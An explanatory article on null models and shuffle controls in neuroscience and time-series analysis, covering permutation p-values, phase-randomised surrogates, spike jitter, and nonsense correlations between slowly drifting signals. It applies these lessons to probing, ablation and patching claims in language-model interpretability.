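# Null baselines for interpretability claims: lessons from shuffle controls in neuroscience

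## What a null model is and what a shuffle tests

A null model is a data set or system that shares chosen properties with the real one but lacks the structure a researcher claims to have found. The researcher runs the same analysis on both. If the result is as strong on the null model, it is not evidence for the claimed structure. Neuroscientists and time-series analysts have used this method for decades, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks such as language models, adopted it more recently. The neuroscience cases come first below because their errors are older and better understood.

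A surrogate is one randomised data set from a null model. A shuffle is a surrogate made by reordering or reassigning parts of the real data. A typical shuffle randomly reassigns the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the people in a study. To compare the real data with the surrogates, researchers compute a single number, the test statistic, on each data set.

### The test, step by step

The statistician Ronald Fisher described the permutation test in 1935 and assumed that its user would go through every possible rearrangement of the data. Except with small data sets, there are far too many to go through, so in practice a computer draws a random sample of them.

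1. Choose a test statistic T for which a high value would favour the claim. This has to happen before the comparison: Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, warn that a statistic tuned to the real data makes a fair comparison with surrogates impossible.
2. Compute T on the real data.
3. Generate B surrogates and compute T on each.
4. Count the surrogates that score at least as high as the real data. With b for that count, the p-value is p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

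If B is 99 and 3 surrogates match or exceed the real data, then p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. By convention, many fields treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as grounds to reject the null hypothesis that the real data are just one more draw from the null model.

That assumption also explains the added 1. If the real data are one more draw, the real score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of coming fourth or better is 4 in 100. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) sets out the argument formally. Under the null hypothesis, the count takes each of the values 0, 1, ..., B with probability 1/(B + 1), so the probability of a count of b or lower is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Dividing b by B instead gives 0.030 in the example, which is a little too low, and gives zero whenever no surrogate reaches the real score. In the paper's genetics example, a researcher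 who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and leaves out the 1 should expect about 30 genes with p = 0 even if no gene has any effect. No correction for the number of tests can remove them, because multiplying a p-value of zero by any number still gives zero.

The formula gives a p-value that is slightly too large when random shuffles can repeat one another or the original order. For two groups of five, 100 shuffles and a count of 3, Phipson and Smyth report an exact p-value of 0.0376, while the formula gives 0.0396.

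With 19 surrogates, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The test uses only the rank of the real score, so p is still 0.05 even if that score far exceeds all 19. Schreiber and Schmitz therefore give 19 as the minimum for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 39 for a two-sided test. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using copies of a network with random weights as the surrogates.

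A false positive is a rejection of a true null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test at the 5% level produces a false positive at most 5% of the time, but that limit applies to each test separately, so the chance of at least one false positive can be much higher when many tests are run. The salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responsive" brain regions using a standard analysis that tested many small volumes of the image without correcting for the number of tests.

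Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and low power makes a negative result hard to interpret. Schreiber and Schmitz tested a monthly climate index covering 1866 to 1994 for nonlinear structure and could not distinguish it from its 99 surrogates. They wrote that the underlying process might be linear, or that the statistic might have no power to detect the kind of nonlinearity present. They thought the most likely explanation was that the climate is nonlinear but one monthly series captures too little of it to show this.

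### When a shuffle is valid

All this assumes that the surrogates represent what the real data would look like under the null hypothesis. For shuffles, this condition is called exchangeability. A shuffle is valid only if the null hypothesis makes the shuffled arrangement as likely as the observed one. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) states this formally as the requirement that rearranging the data leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged.

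Brain scans from a single session do not meet this condition. Successive functional MRI images resemble each other whatever the person is doing. This similarity of a signal to itself at later times is called autocorrelation. Shuffling the images in time destroys it, so the shuffled sequences are much less likely than the real one even if the task has no effect. *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* describes keeping the images in order and shuffling the task labels of the trials instead. This works if the experimenter randomised the trials and spaced them far enough apart to be independent.

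A subtler failure arises when a researcher tests for a difference between the sexes in data where age also has an effect, a case that Winkler and colleagues mention. In an invented example, twenty people press a button when a light comes on. Every young person takes 300 milliseconds and every old person 400, regardless of sex. But eight of the ten men are young, and only two of the ten women are, so the men average 320 milliseconds and the women 380. The shuffle reassigns the labels "man" and "woman" at random, ten of each. Only 2,126 of the 184,756 possible assignments make the women's average at least 60 milliseconds slower than the men's. The p-value is therefore 0.012, and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

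The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that the labels are interchangeable. That hypothesis requires both that sex has no effect on speed and that the men and women do not differ in anything else that affects speed. Rejecting it shows only that at least one of these conditions is false. In this example, only the second is false, because the men and women differ in age. Age is nuisance structure, meaning real structure in the data that is not the claimed effect but can produce the same statistic.

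A better shuffle swaps labels only among people of the same age. Every surrogate then has eight young men and two young women, every one gives a gap of exactly 60 milliseconds, and p = 1. (Where the nuisance variable comes in degrees and not in groups, Winkler and colleagues favour estimating its effect, shuffling only what is left over, and adding the effect back before computing the statistic.)

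For any null model, it helps to ask what it preserves, what it destroys, and therefore which rival explanation it can rule out. The free shuffle preserves each person's age and reaction time but destroys the links between sex and age and between sex and speed, so it can rule out only luck. The same-age shuffle preserves the link between sex and age, so it can also rule out age. *Functional connectivity-based attractor dynamics of the human brain* has a table listing what each of its null models leaves unchanged and what it destroys. This practice is worth copying, because without such a table a reader may not know which hypothesis was rejected. Liegeois, Yeo and Van de Ville (2021), in *Interpreting null models of resting-state functional MRI dynamics*, point out that the hypothesis behind a null model is sometimes unclear.

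Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, place null models on a spectrum from liberal to conservative. A more conservative null preserves more properties of the real data, so it is harder for a pattern to stand out against it. For a map of the connections between brain regions, a liberal null might keep only the number of connections and place them at random. A more conservative one would also keep the number of connections each region has and their approximate lengths. If a pattern stands out against the liberal null but not the conservative one, the properties that the conservative null preserves are enough to explain it.

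In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov thinks the field has relied far too heavily on null models that are easy to beat. Rubinov calls them strawmen because they leave out known features of the brain, so a new hypothesis can beat them merely by redescribing those features. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

A stricter shuffle can also miss a real effect, however. If all ten men had been young and all ten women old, the same-age shuffle could not have changed anything, and p would have been 1 however much sex mattered. *Dynamic functional connectivity to tile the spatiotemporal mosaic of brain states* (Van De Ville and Liégeois, 2024) makes a related point about the resting brain. A sufficiently strong null model reproduces many of the time-varying features that researchers extract from scans, but those features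 may still reflect real neuronal activity.

### The parts of a language model and the tools for studying them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Attention is the step in which a layer updates the vector at one position with information from other positions, usually earlier ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before their final answer.

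Researchers study activations with three basic tools. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular. Ablation means removing all or part of an activation, or replacing it with an uninformative value. Patching means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another and measuring the change in output.

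### Present, important, perturbable, used

Researchers can use these tools to support four different claims about a piece of information inside a model, and the claims are easy to confuse.

- The information is present: a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The component that carries it is important: the model does worse without it.
- It is perturbable: changing it moves the output.
- The model uses the information as claimed: on ordinary inputs, with nobody intervening, the information reaches the output by the route and for the purpose that the claim describes.

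The presence of information in a network is the easiest claim to show and implies the least. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, compared networks whose training task required a grammatical property, such as verb tense, with networks whose task did not. Their probes predicted the property about equally well in both. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker gap between what a probe can decode and what a model outputs. On trials where the model had just given a wrong answer, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

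Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer models on a task simple enough for them to know what a solution requires. In strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. Probes could predict nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but ablating the directions that carried depth did not reduce those models' accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket back to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by only 0.014. Blocking a random link is the null here. It keeps the intervention but randomizes the target, so the small drop rules out the explanation that blocking any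 link would have done the same damage. Patching also implicated attention, since inserting clean activations into a corrupted run had no effect before the second layer's attention step but restored the right answer every time after it.

Even so, calling depth "present but unused" would be too strong, because Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the calculation that decides where attention goes and found that the depth and distance directions take part in it. An ablation or patch that has no effect may have missed the route the model uses. The same caveat applies to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026). Patching late layers, which hold well-ordered information about the size of numbers, did not affect comparisons of numbers, but the patch acted along a single direction and the models may encode size in other ways too.

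Ablations that do have an effect are also ambiguous, because the effect may partly reflect how other components respond. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which draws much the same distinctions from the history of neuroscience, gives the example of the zebra finch. Briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but destroying it permanently causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing upset downstream circuits, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. In language models, the measured effect can also understate what a component was doing. After researchers ablate an attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention), later components partly compensate for its loss.

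An intervention can change a model's output and still count against the claim being tested. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small model at a stage of training when it scored below chance on a task involving a repeated name. A direction in the model's activations separated repeated names from new ones and seemed a likely cause of the errors. If it was the cause, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the experimenters subtracted four times as much, so the proposed explanation of the direction's role was wrong.

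To say that a model relies on its internal reasoning is to assert use as claimed, but people often support this with evidence for the other three instead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which published conclusions go further than the methods support. Probing supports a claim about association, and an intervention supports a claim about the effects of that intervention. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs and to derive predictions that a rival account would not share, such as where and when an intervention should take effect and which later quantities should or should not change.

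The null also has to match the claim. If a probe does better on real labels than on shuffled ones, that rules out luck and supports the claim that the information is present in the model, but it leaves open whether the model uses it. To test use, a researcher needs a comparison that keeps the information, matches the size of any disturbance, and removes only the proposed use.

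## Surrogate time series: randomised phases and jittered spikes

Around 1980 chaos became a popular subject, and scientists began to look for it in all kinds of recordings. A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, but its output looks irregular because small differences in its state grow quickly. Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, count the prediction of a ball's path on a roulette wheel among the early successes. Researchers then reported chaos in natural records, but others doubted these reports because the detection algorithms could also give positive results on filtered noise, which is a series of random numbers smoothed or mixed so that each value depends partly on earlier ones. By the early 1990s researchers were asking the more modest question of whether an irregular signal contained any nonlinear structure at all or could be filtered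 noise.

In 1992 James Theiler and colleagues proposed testing whether a signal is more than filtered noise by comparing it with randomised copies of itself. The copies keep the signal's mean, variance and autocorrelation but are otherwise random. Filtered noise comes from a linear process, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus fresh noise, for example 0.7 times the previous value plus a random number. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the rule stays the same over time, those three properties describe the process completely. So if such a process produced the signal, it could equally well have produced any of the copies.

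### Four ways to randomise a series

The crudest method is random reordering, which shuffles the values in time and so keeps the values but destroys their order. It tests the null hypothesis that the values are independent draws from one distribution. Almost any smooth signal will lead to rejection, which shows only that the order of the values matters.

Phase randomisation is more conservative. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the point in its cycle at which it starts). The squared amplitudes make up the power spectrum, which determines the autocorrelation, so the phases can change freely without altering the autocorrelation.

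1. Take the Fourier transform of the series.
2. Keep every amplitude and replace the phases with random angles, in matched pairs so that the result is a series of real numbers.
3. Transform back.

The series (4, 2, 0, 2) consists of its mean, 2, plus a single wave of amplitude 2, so the value at step n is 2 + 2 cos(90° × n), with n running from 0 to 3. Shifting the wave's phase, the only one there is to change, by 45 degrees gives 2 + 2 cos(90° × n + 45°), which is about (3.41, 0.59, 0.59, 3.41). Both series have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. In both, the circular autocorrelation, which treats the first value as following the last, is 0 at a lag of one step and −1 at a lag of two. However, the surrogate contains none of the original values. Shuffling the original into the order (4, 0, 2, 2) keeps its values but changes the autocorrelation to −0.5 at a lag of one step and 0 at a lag of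 two.

Schreiber and Schmitz (1996) point out in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* that few recorded signals are Gaussian, so the change in values matters. If an instrument with a nonlinear scale measures a linear Gaussian process, the readings will not be Gaussian, and a phase-randomised surrogate will not reproduce their distribution. A test could then reject the null hypothesis because of the instrument's scale, which is rarely of interest.

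Theiler and colleagues addressed this with the amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT), which tries to undo the instrument's effect, randomises the phases, and then reapplies the effect.

1. Draw as many Gaussian random numbers as there are data points, and arrange them in the same rank order as the data, with the largest where the data are largest, and so on down.
2. Randomise the phases of this Gaussian series.
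3. Arrange the original values in the rank order of the result.

An AAFT surrogate has exactly the original values, but step 3 disturbs the autocorrelation. Schreiber and Schmitz's iterated version, IAAFT, repeatedly corrects the disturbance.

1. Store the sorted values and the Fourier amplitudes of the data, then shuffle the data.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the shuffled series, replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases, and transform back. This restores the spectrum and alters the values.
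3. Replace the values with the stored ones in rank order. This restores the values and disturbs the spectrum a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the order stops changing or the spectrum is close enough.

A finite surrogate generally cannot satisfy both constraints exactly unless it is just the original series started at a different point. The values of the four-point series, for example, have twelve distinct orders, and only four of them, (4, 2, 0, 2) and its rotations, have the right autocorrelation. Longer series have many more orders to choose from. In Schreiber and Schmitz's simulations, the mismatch in the spectrum shrank with each iteration until it levelled off, and the remaining mismatch was smaller for longer series.

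| Method | Preserves | Destroys | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reordering | The values | All order in time | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Phase randomisation | Mean, variance, autocorrelation | The distribution of values, and any nonlinear structure | A linear Gaussian process |
| AAFT | The values exactly, the autocorrelation roughly | Other structure in time | A linear Gaussian process seen through a fixed, steadily rising scale |
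| IAAFT | The values exactly, the autocorrelation closely | Other structure in time | A linear Gaussian process seen through a fixed scale |

These recipes apply to any ordered series of numbers, not only those from physics. The series could be a neuron's firing rate from one trial to the next or the value of one activation across the tokens of a text.

Rejecting even the last null hypothesis in the table does not establish nonlinear dynamics. Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of an instrument whose reading depends jointly on the current and previous values of the process it measures. The test will correctly reject the null hypothesis, even though that process may be linear. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (Guarín, Delgado and Orozco, 2011) makes the general point that such a test can determine only what the data are not.

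### Constrained and typical realisations

All four methods force each surrogate to share certain measured properties of the recording. Theiler and Prichard called such surrogates constrained realisations. The alternative is to use typical realisations, which are simulated from a linear model fitted to the recording. If the recording has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.70, typical realisations might have values of 0.66 or 0.73, while constrained ones stay at or very near 0.70.

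The scatter is a problem because the null hypothesis covers many linear processes, and the researcher does not know which one produced the data. A statistic that responds to autocorrelation may differ between the data and the simulations only because the fitted model was slightly wrong. Typical realisations are therefore safe only with a pivotal statistic, one whose distribution is the same for every process that the null hypothesis allows. Such statistics are hard to construct. Constraining the surrogates removes the differences, which is why Guarín and colleagues prefer it.

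A drawback of constrained surrogates is that they resemble one another much more than independent recordings of the same process would. Räth and Monetti (2008), in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, measured how much the power spectrum varied across independent runs of a simple linear process and across one set of constrained surrogates. The index of variation was 1.04 for the runs and 0.016 for the surrogates. Researchers often express a result as the number of standard deviations between the real score and the average surrogate score. When the surrogates are nearly identical, the standard deviation is tiny, so a trivial mismatch can look like a large effect.

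### False alarms and missed structure

AAFT's last step flattens the power spectrum. Schreiber and Schmitz compared 19 AAFT surrogates with 4,096 measurements of a sleep apnoea patient's breathing rate. The surrogates had too little power at the main peak of the spectrum and too much at low and high frequencies.

To find out how much this matters, they simulated a strongly autocorrelated linear process, distorted its values with a fixed function, and tested the result for nonlinearity, using the error in predicting the series from its own past as the test statistic. The null hypothesis was true, but a test at the 5% level with AAFT surrogates rejected it in 66% of 300 trials. About seven rounds of IAAFT brought the rate down to the expected 5%. They call the example particularly dramatic because the correlations were so strong, but many natural signals are also strongly autocorrelated.

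Kugiumtzis, in *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*, found a second way AAFT can fail. AAFT assumes that a higher underlying value always gives a higher reading. Squaring breaks this assumption, since −2 and 2 both become 4, and AAFT surrogates of squared data then have the wrong autocorrelation. Annual sunspot numbers behave much like squared data. Kugiumtzis compared them with their surrogates using a series of predictive models, starting with purely linear ones. Linear models cannot detect nonlinearity, so the data and the surrogates should have agreed at that stage, but the AAFT surrogates did not match the data. Including a statistic on which the null model should match the data is therefore an easy and useful way to notice when the null model is broken.

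The same fault can hide an effect. For an index of magnetic activity around the Earth, the AAFT surrogates differed marginally from the data on linear models but not on nonlinear ones. That pattern makes no sense as a finding about the data. With IAAFT, the difference rose from 1 to 7 standard deviations once the model included a nonlinear term.

IAAFT did less well in some of Kugiumtzis's simulations, where the test rejected true null hypotheses far more than 5% of the time. The final reordering left a small error in the autocorrelation, and the surrogates varied very little. Schreiber and Schmitz did not see this problem with their own process and a rank-based test, so it seems to depend on the signal and on how one scores the difference.

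AAFT and IAAFT can also fail in a less obvious way, because they start with random phases but don't check that the phases are still random at the end. Schreiber and Schmitz suspected in 1996 that the iterations might succeed partly by adjusting the phases, which would put nonlinear structure into the surrogates. *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (Räth, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2012) confirmed this for two recordings, the X-ray brightness of the galaxy Mrk 766 and more than a century of daily returns on the Dow Jones index. Räth and colleagues made 200 surrogates of each kind and measured the correlation between the phases of nearby waves. At some spacings, more than half of the AAFT or IAAFT surrogates had correlations outside the range expected by chance.

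Against AAFT and IAAFT surrogates, neither the galaxy recording nor the stock index reached the threshold of 3 standard deviations for nonlinearity. Räth and colleagues then converted the values to a Gaussian distribution and used plain phase randomisation, which guarantees random phases. The difference rose to as much as 8 standard deviations for the galaxy and 6 for the stock index. An astronomer relying on the first result could have kept a linear model of the galaxy's brightness that the second result rules out.

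Räth and Monetti had earlier tested surrogates on the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system whose nonlinearity, unlike that of a galaxy or a stock market, is known independently of the tests. They took 100 AAFT and IAAFT surrogates of a noisy Lorenz series, treated each as data, and made 20 new surrogates of it with an algorithm that keeps the phases random. Each old surrogate was more predictable than all 20 of its new ones, which gives p = 1/21, or 0.048, for every one of the 100 series, though none was supposed to contain nonlinear structure. When Räth and Monetti let the spectra of their surrogates vary more naturally, the test with IAAFT surrogates gave a score of 2.1, too low to detect the Lorenz system's nonlinearity at the 3-standard-deviation threshold, while the test with their own algorithm gave 5.9.

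Räth and colleagues conclude that researchers should test separately for an uneven scale and for nonlinear dynamics, using Gaussian-converted data for the second test. Kugiumtzis had already objected to that procedure. It is not clear why a result for the converted data should carry over to the original. IAAFT keeps the real values but may hide an effect, while conversion gives clean surrogates of a slightly different signal.

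All these methods also assume that the signal is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. The surrogates are stationary even when the recording is not. Guarín López, Orozco Gutierrez and Delgado Trejos (2010), in *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series*, simulated a damped oscillator whose period slowly lengthened and shortened. The process was linear at every moment, but the IAAFT test rejected the null hypothesis because the period drifted. The drift is nuisance structure, like age in the reaction-time example, and it would have been wrong to read the rejection as evidence of nonlinearity.

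One remedy is to randomise only the phases of the fast waves and leave the slow ones alone, so that the surrogates keep the drift. With such surrogates, Guarín López and colleagues no longer rejected the null hypothesis for the oscillator. The researcher now has to choose a cut-off frequency, however. If it is too high, the surrogates are almost copies of the data and the test can miss real nonlinearity. If it is too low, the drift disappears from the surrogates and the false alarms return. (The Fourier transform also treats the end of a recording as joined to its beginning, so a large jump between the two adds spurious fast waves. Appending a time-reversed copy of the recording before the transform removes the jump.)

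### Jittered spikes and the width of the window

Neuroscientists face a similar choice of scale when they study spike trains, the lists of times at which neurons fired. They have long disputed whether the brain uses the timing of spikes down to the millisecond or only their rate. Pairs of neurons often fire within a millisecond of each other. That could reflect precise coordination, or both neurons might fire faster at the same moments and so coincide more often by chance.

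Shuffling trials does not separate millisecond coordination between neurons from slower changes in a shared firing rate. The method pairs one neuron's spikes on each trial with the other neuron's spikes on a randomly chosen trial. Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, simulated two neurons over 100 one-second trials. Both followed the same fluctuating rate, which differed on every trial and averaged 50 spikes a second, but given that rate they fired independently. Their spikes coincided to within a millisecond 575 times, compared with about 500 expected from two independent neurons firing at a steady 50 spikes a second. The trial shuffle rejected the hypothesis that the neurons were independent, because it had destroyed the slow relationship between them along with any fast one. The rejection was correct because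 the neurons shared a rate, but the simulation included no millisecond coordination.

Jitter destroys only the fast one. Its strict form, interval jitter, works as follows.

1. Cut the recording into windows of a fixed width, say 20 milliseconds, without looking at where the spikes fall.
2. Move each spike to a random point within its own window.
3. Count the coincidences, and repeat many times.

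Every surrogate has the same number of spikes in each window as the real recording. It therefore keeps changes in rate from one window to the next, including those that the neurons share, but randomises the timing within each window. The null hypothesis is that, given these counts, all possible positions of the spikes within their windows are equally likely.

The conclusion a jitter test supports therefore depends on the width of its window. Suppose two neurons each fire once in the same window, less than a millisecond apart. If the window is w milliseconds wide, two randomly placed spikes would be that close with probability 1 − (1 − 1/w)², which is about 10% for a 20-millisecond window, 36% for a 5-millisecond window and 75% for a 2-millisecond window. A rejection with 20-millisecond windows shows that the spikes have some structure finer than 20 milliseconds, but not that the neurons are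 accurate to 1 millisecond, because a shared burst of activity lasting 10 milliseconds could produce the same result. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* states the underlying assumption that shared changes in rate are slow compared with the coincidences of interest.

Hatsopoulos, Geman and colleagues (2003), in *At what time scale does the nervous system operate?*, applied an early form of jitter to 224 pairs of neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. They moved the spikes of one neuron in each pair by up to 1, 2 or 4 milliseconds in either direction. At a threshold where chance would give 1%, they found significant synchrony in 6.7%, 7.6% and 3.6% of pairs respectively, and they concluded that the motor cortex operates on a very fine time scale. However, they also widened their definition of a coincidence each time, from half a millisecond to 2 milliseconds,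 so the three percentages don't isolate the effect of the jitter size.

They listed two weaknesses themselves. First, a neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, and some neurons fire in rapid bursts, so a single neuron can have fine timing without any coordination with others. Second, the null hypothesis requires the firing rate to be exactly constant within a window. Real rates never are, so with enough data the test would reject the null hypothesis even if the rate changed very slowly. Amarasingham and colleagues address the second weakness. The researcher states how much the rate may change within a window, for example by 25%, and the computer places the spikes according to the permitted slope that produces the most coincidences. If the real number of coincidences is still extreme, no permitted change in rate can explain it.

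A third weakness was that Hatsopoulos and colleagues centred the range of movement on each original spike instead of using fixed windows. This breaks exchangeability, because the real spikes sit in the middle of their ranges and the surrogate spikes do not. Amarasingham and colleagues conclude that spike-centred jitter should not count as a hypothesis test. Others had worried that jitter methods reject the null hypothesis too rarely, and Platkiewicz, Stark and Amarasingham, in *Spike-centered jitter can mistake temporal structure*, found that distinguishing spike-centred from fixed-window jitter resolves the issue.

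### Six spike surrogates on data with nothing to find

Spike-centred jitter, also called uniform dithering, still remained a standard choice. In *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022) compared it with five alternatives for detecting repeated patterns in which several neurons fire in a fixed sequence. They used recordings of about 100 neurons at a time from the motor cortex of two monkeys that reached for and grasped an object. From these they built artificial data with the same changes in firing rate but with every neuron firing independently, so any significant pattern was a false positive.

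They simulated the neurons with two models. One imposed a dead time, a short period after each spike in which the neuron could not fire. The other made the intervals between spikes more regular than they would be by chance. Each model produced 48 data sets. All six methods either moved spikes by up to about 25 milliseconds or shuffled them within 50-millisecond windows.

| Surrogate | False patterns, dead-time model | False patterns, regular model |
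|---|---|---|
| Uniform dithering | 522 | 302 |
| Uniform dithering that respects the dead time | about 14 | 52 |
| Each of the other four methods | about 14 | about 9 |

The excess arose because the surrogates lost more spikes than the real data in a later step of the analysis. The pattern search divides time into 5-millisecond bins and records only whether a neuron fired in each bin, so two spikes in one bin count as one. Real neurons seldom fire twice within 5 milliseconds, but dithering moves spikes independently and often puts two in the same bin. In the monkey recordings, some neurons lost up to 10% more of their spikes in the surrogates than in the real data. With fewer spikes, the surrogates contained fewer accidental patterns, which lowered the threshold for significance. In one simulated example, a pattern of three spikes needed 25 repetitions to count as significant against uniform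 dithering and 28 against a better surrogate.

That better surrogate is trial shifting, which Stella and colleagues recommend. It moves all of a neuron's spikes on a trial by the same random amount, with a different amount for each neuron and each trial. This keeps the intervals between a neuron's own spikes intact and changes only their alignment with other neurons' spikes. However, all six methods smoothed out sudden changes in the firing rate, which can itself produce false patterns. This may be why even the better methods found about 14 false patterns in the dead-time data. Most of the affected data sets had just one, whereas a test at the 5% level should find a false pattern in only two or three of the 48 data sets.

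In the real recordings, uniform dithering gave 324 significant patterns, most of them probably false, and trial shifting gave 21. Stella and colleagues accept the patterns from every method except uniform dithering, partly because the other methods largely agreed on which neurons took part and with what delays. But 21 is not far above the 14 or so patterns that appeared in artificial data with no coordination. Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the false patterns in the artificial data passed all six methods.

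## Neurons that seemed to encode action values: slow signals and false correlations

An animal that chooses repeatedly between two options may keep a running estimate of the reward from each, called an action value. By 2018, most neuroscientists accepted that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn from reward, represent action values. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that neurons unrelated to the task could pass the tests used to support this view.

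Researchers cannot observe an action value directly, so they estimated it from the animal's choices and rewards. In the usual model, when an action with value Q yields reward R (1 or 0), its value becomes Q + α(R − Q), and the other action's value stays the same. The learning rate α sets how fast values change. If α is 0.1, a reward moves a value of 0.50 to 0.55, and no reward moves it to 0.45. Researchers then regressed each neuron's spike count on the two values across trials and classified the neuron as an action-value neuron if its count was significantly related to exactly one of them. Prominent studies using such methods classified 10% to 40% of striatal neurons this way, depending on the significance threshold.

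### Unrelated neurons that pass the test

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned over four blocks of trials. The reward probabilities changed only between blocks, for example from 10% to 90% for the first action. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates actually followed one of the action values. The standard test identified 42% of them and missed the others mainly because spike counts are noisy.

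They then simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, drifting up or down by a small random amount on each trial, and paired them with action values from unrelated sessions. The test classified 42% of these as action-value neurons too. Chance would give just under 10%, because each neuron gets two tests at the 5% level.

Real firing rates need not follow a random walk, so they repeated the regression on recordings that could not contain the simulated action values.

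| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, following an action value | 42% |
| Simulated, random walk | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia (which include the striatum) of rats, paired with simulated action values | 43% |

The false positives from real neurons were as common as the positives in the published studies. The percentages alone were therefore no evidence for action values, although this does not prove that the published neurons were false positives.

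### Why two slow signals correlate

The standard test assumes that trials are independent, but action values and firing rates both change slowly. Action values change slowly because the animal learns gradually, and firing rates do so for reasons that include fatigue, boredom and small movements of the electrode. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a neuron that the electrode loses after 100 trials. If stimuli happen to appear mostly on the left during those trials and mostly on the right afterwards, standard statistics will show a strong relationship between the neuron's firing and the stimulus side, even though each changed only once and the changes coincided by chance.

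We can calculate the size of the error for a simple case with two independent series of 200 points, each with an autocorrelation of 0.9 at a lag of one step, 0.81 at two steps, and so on. If the points within each series were independent, the correlation between the two series would have a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.071. The usual 5% cutoff is therefore ±0.139 (1.96 × 0.071).

Autocorrelation makes the correlation between the series vary more. By a standard approximation, its variance grows by the factor

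1 + 2(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + ...),

where aₖ and bₖ are the autocorrelations of the two series at a lag of k steps. Here each product aₖbₖ is 0.81 to the power k, and the sum comes to (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5. Dividing 200 by 9.5 gives an effective sample size of about 21. The true standard deviation is therefore 1/√21, or 0.218, and the cutoff of 0.139 is only 0.64 standard deviations from zero. Two unrelated series will exceed it about 52% of the time.

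The formula also shows that the error occurs only when both series change slowly. If either one is independent from point to point, every product is zero and the ordinary test is valid. Longer recordings don't help, because the cutoff and the true standard deviation shrink by the same factor. With 2,000 points, the false-positive rate is still 52%. For random walks, the rate rises with the number of trials. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of neurons falsely identified as encoding action values did not fall.

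The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. The problem gets worse when researchers combine several neurons. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them together to predict an unrelated variable. An ordinary regression test gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations.

### Why shuffling trials does not help

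Comparing the real correlation with correlations from shuffled spike counts reproduces the faulty cutoff, because shuffling the counts across trials destroys the autocorrelation that causes the error. In the example above, the shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.071, and 95% of them would lie within 0.139 of zero. A researcher who ran the shuffle because they distrusted the standard cutoff would then find the error harder to notice, since the second test seems to confirm the first.

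Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed this by correlating the activity of about 40,000 neurons from 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin during each recording.

| Test | Neurons significantly correlated with Bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 70.5% |
| Standard test, corrected for the number of tests | 34.7% |
| Shuffled prices | 41.5% |
| Prices from other times | 5.6% |
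| Prices shifted within the session | 4.2% |

The drop from 70.5% to 41.5% may mean that the shuffle test counted correlations in only one direction, because a two-sided shuffle test should give nearly the same result as the standard test. Even the lower rate was about eight times what it should have been. When Meijer instead correlated the neurons with random numbers, which have no autocorrelation, the standard test gave 4.9%.

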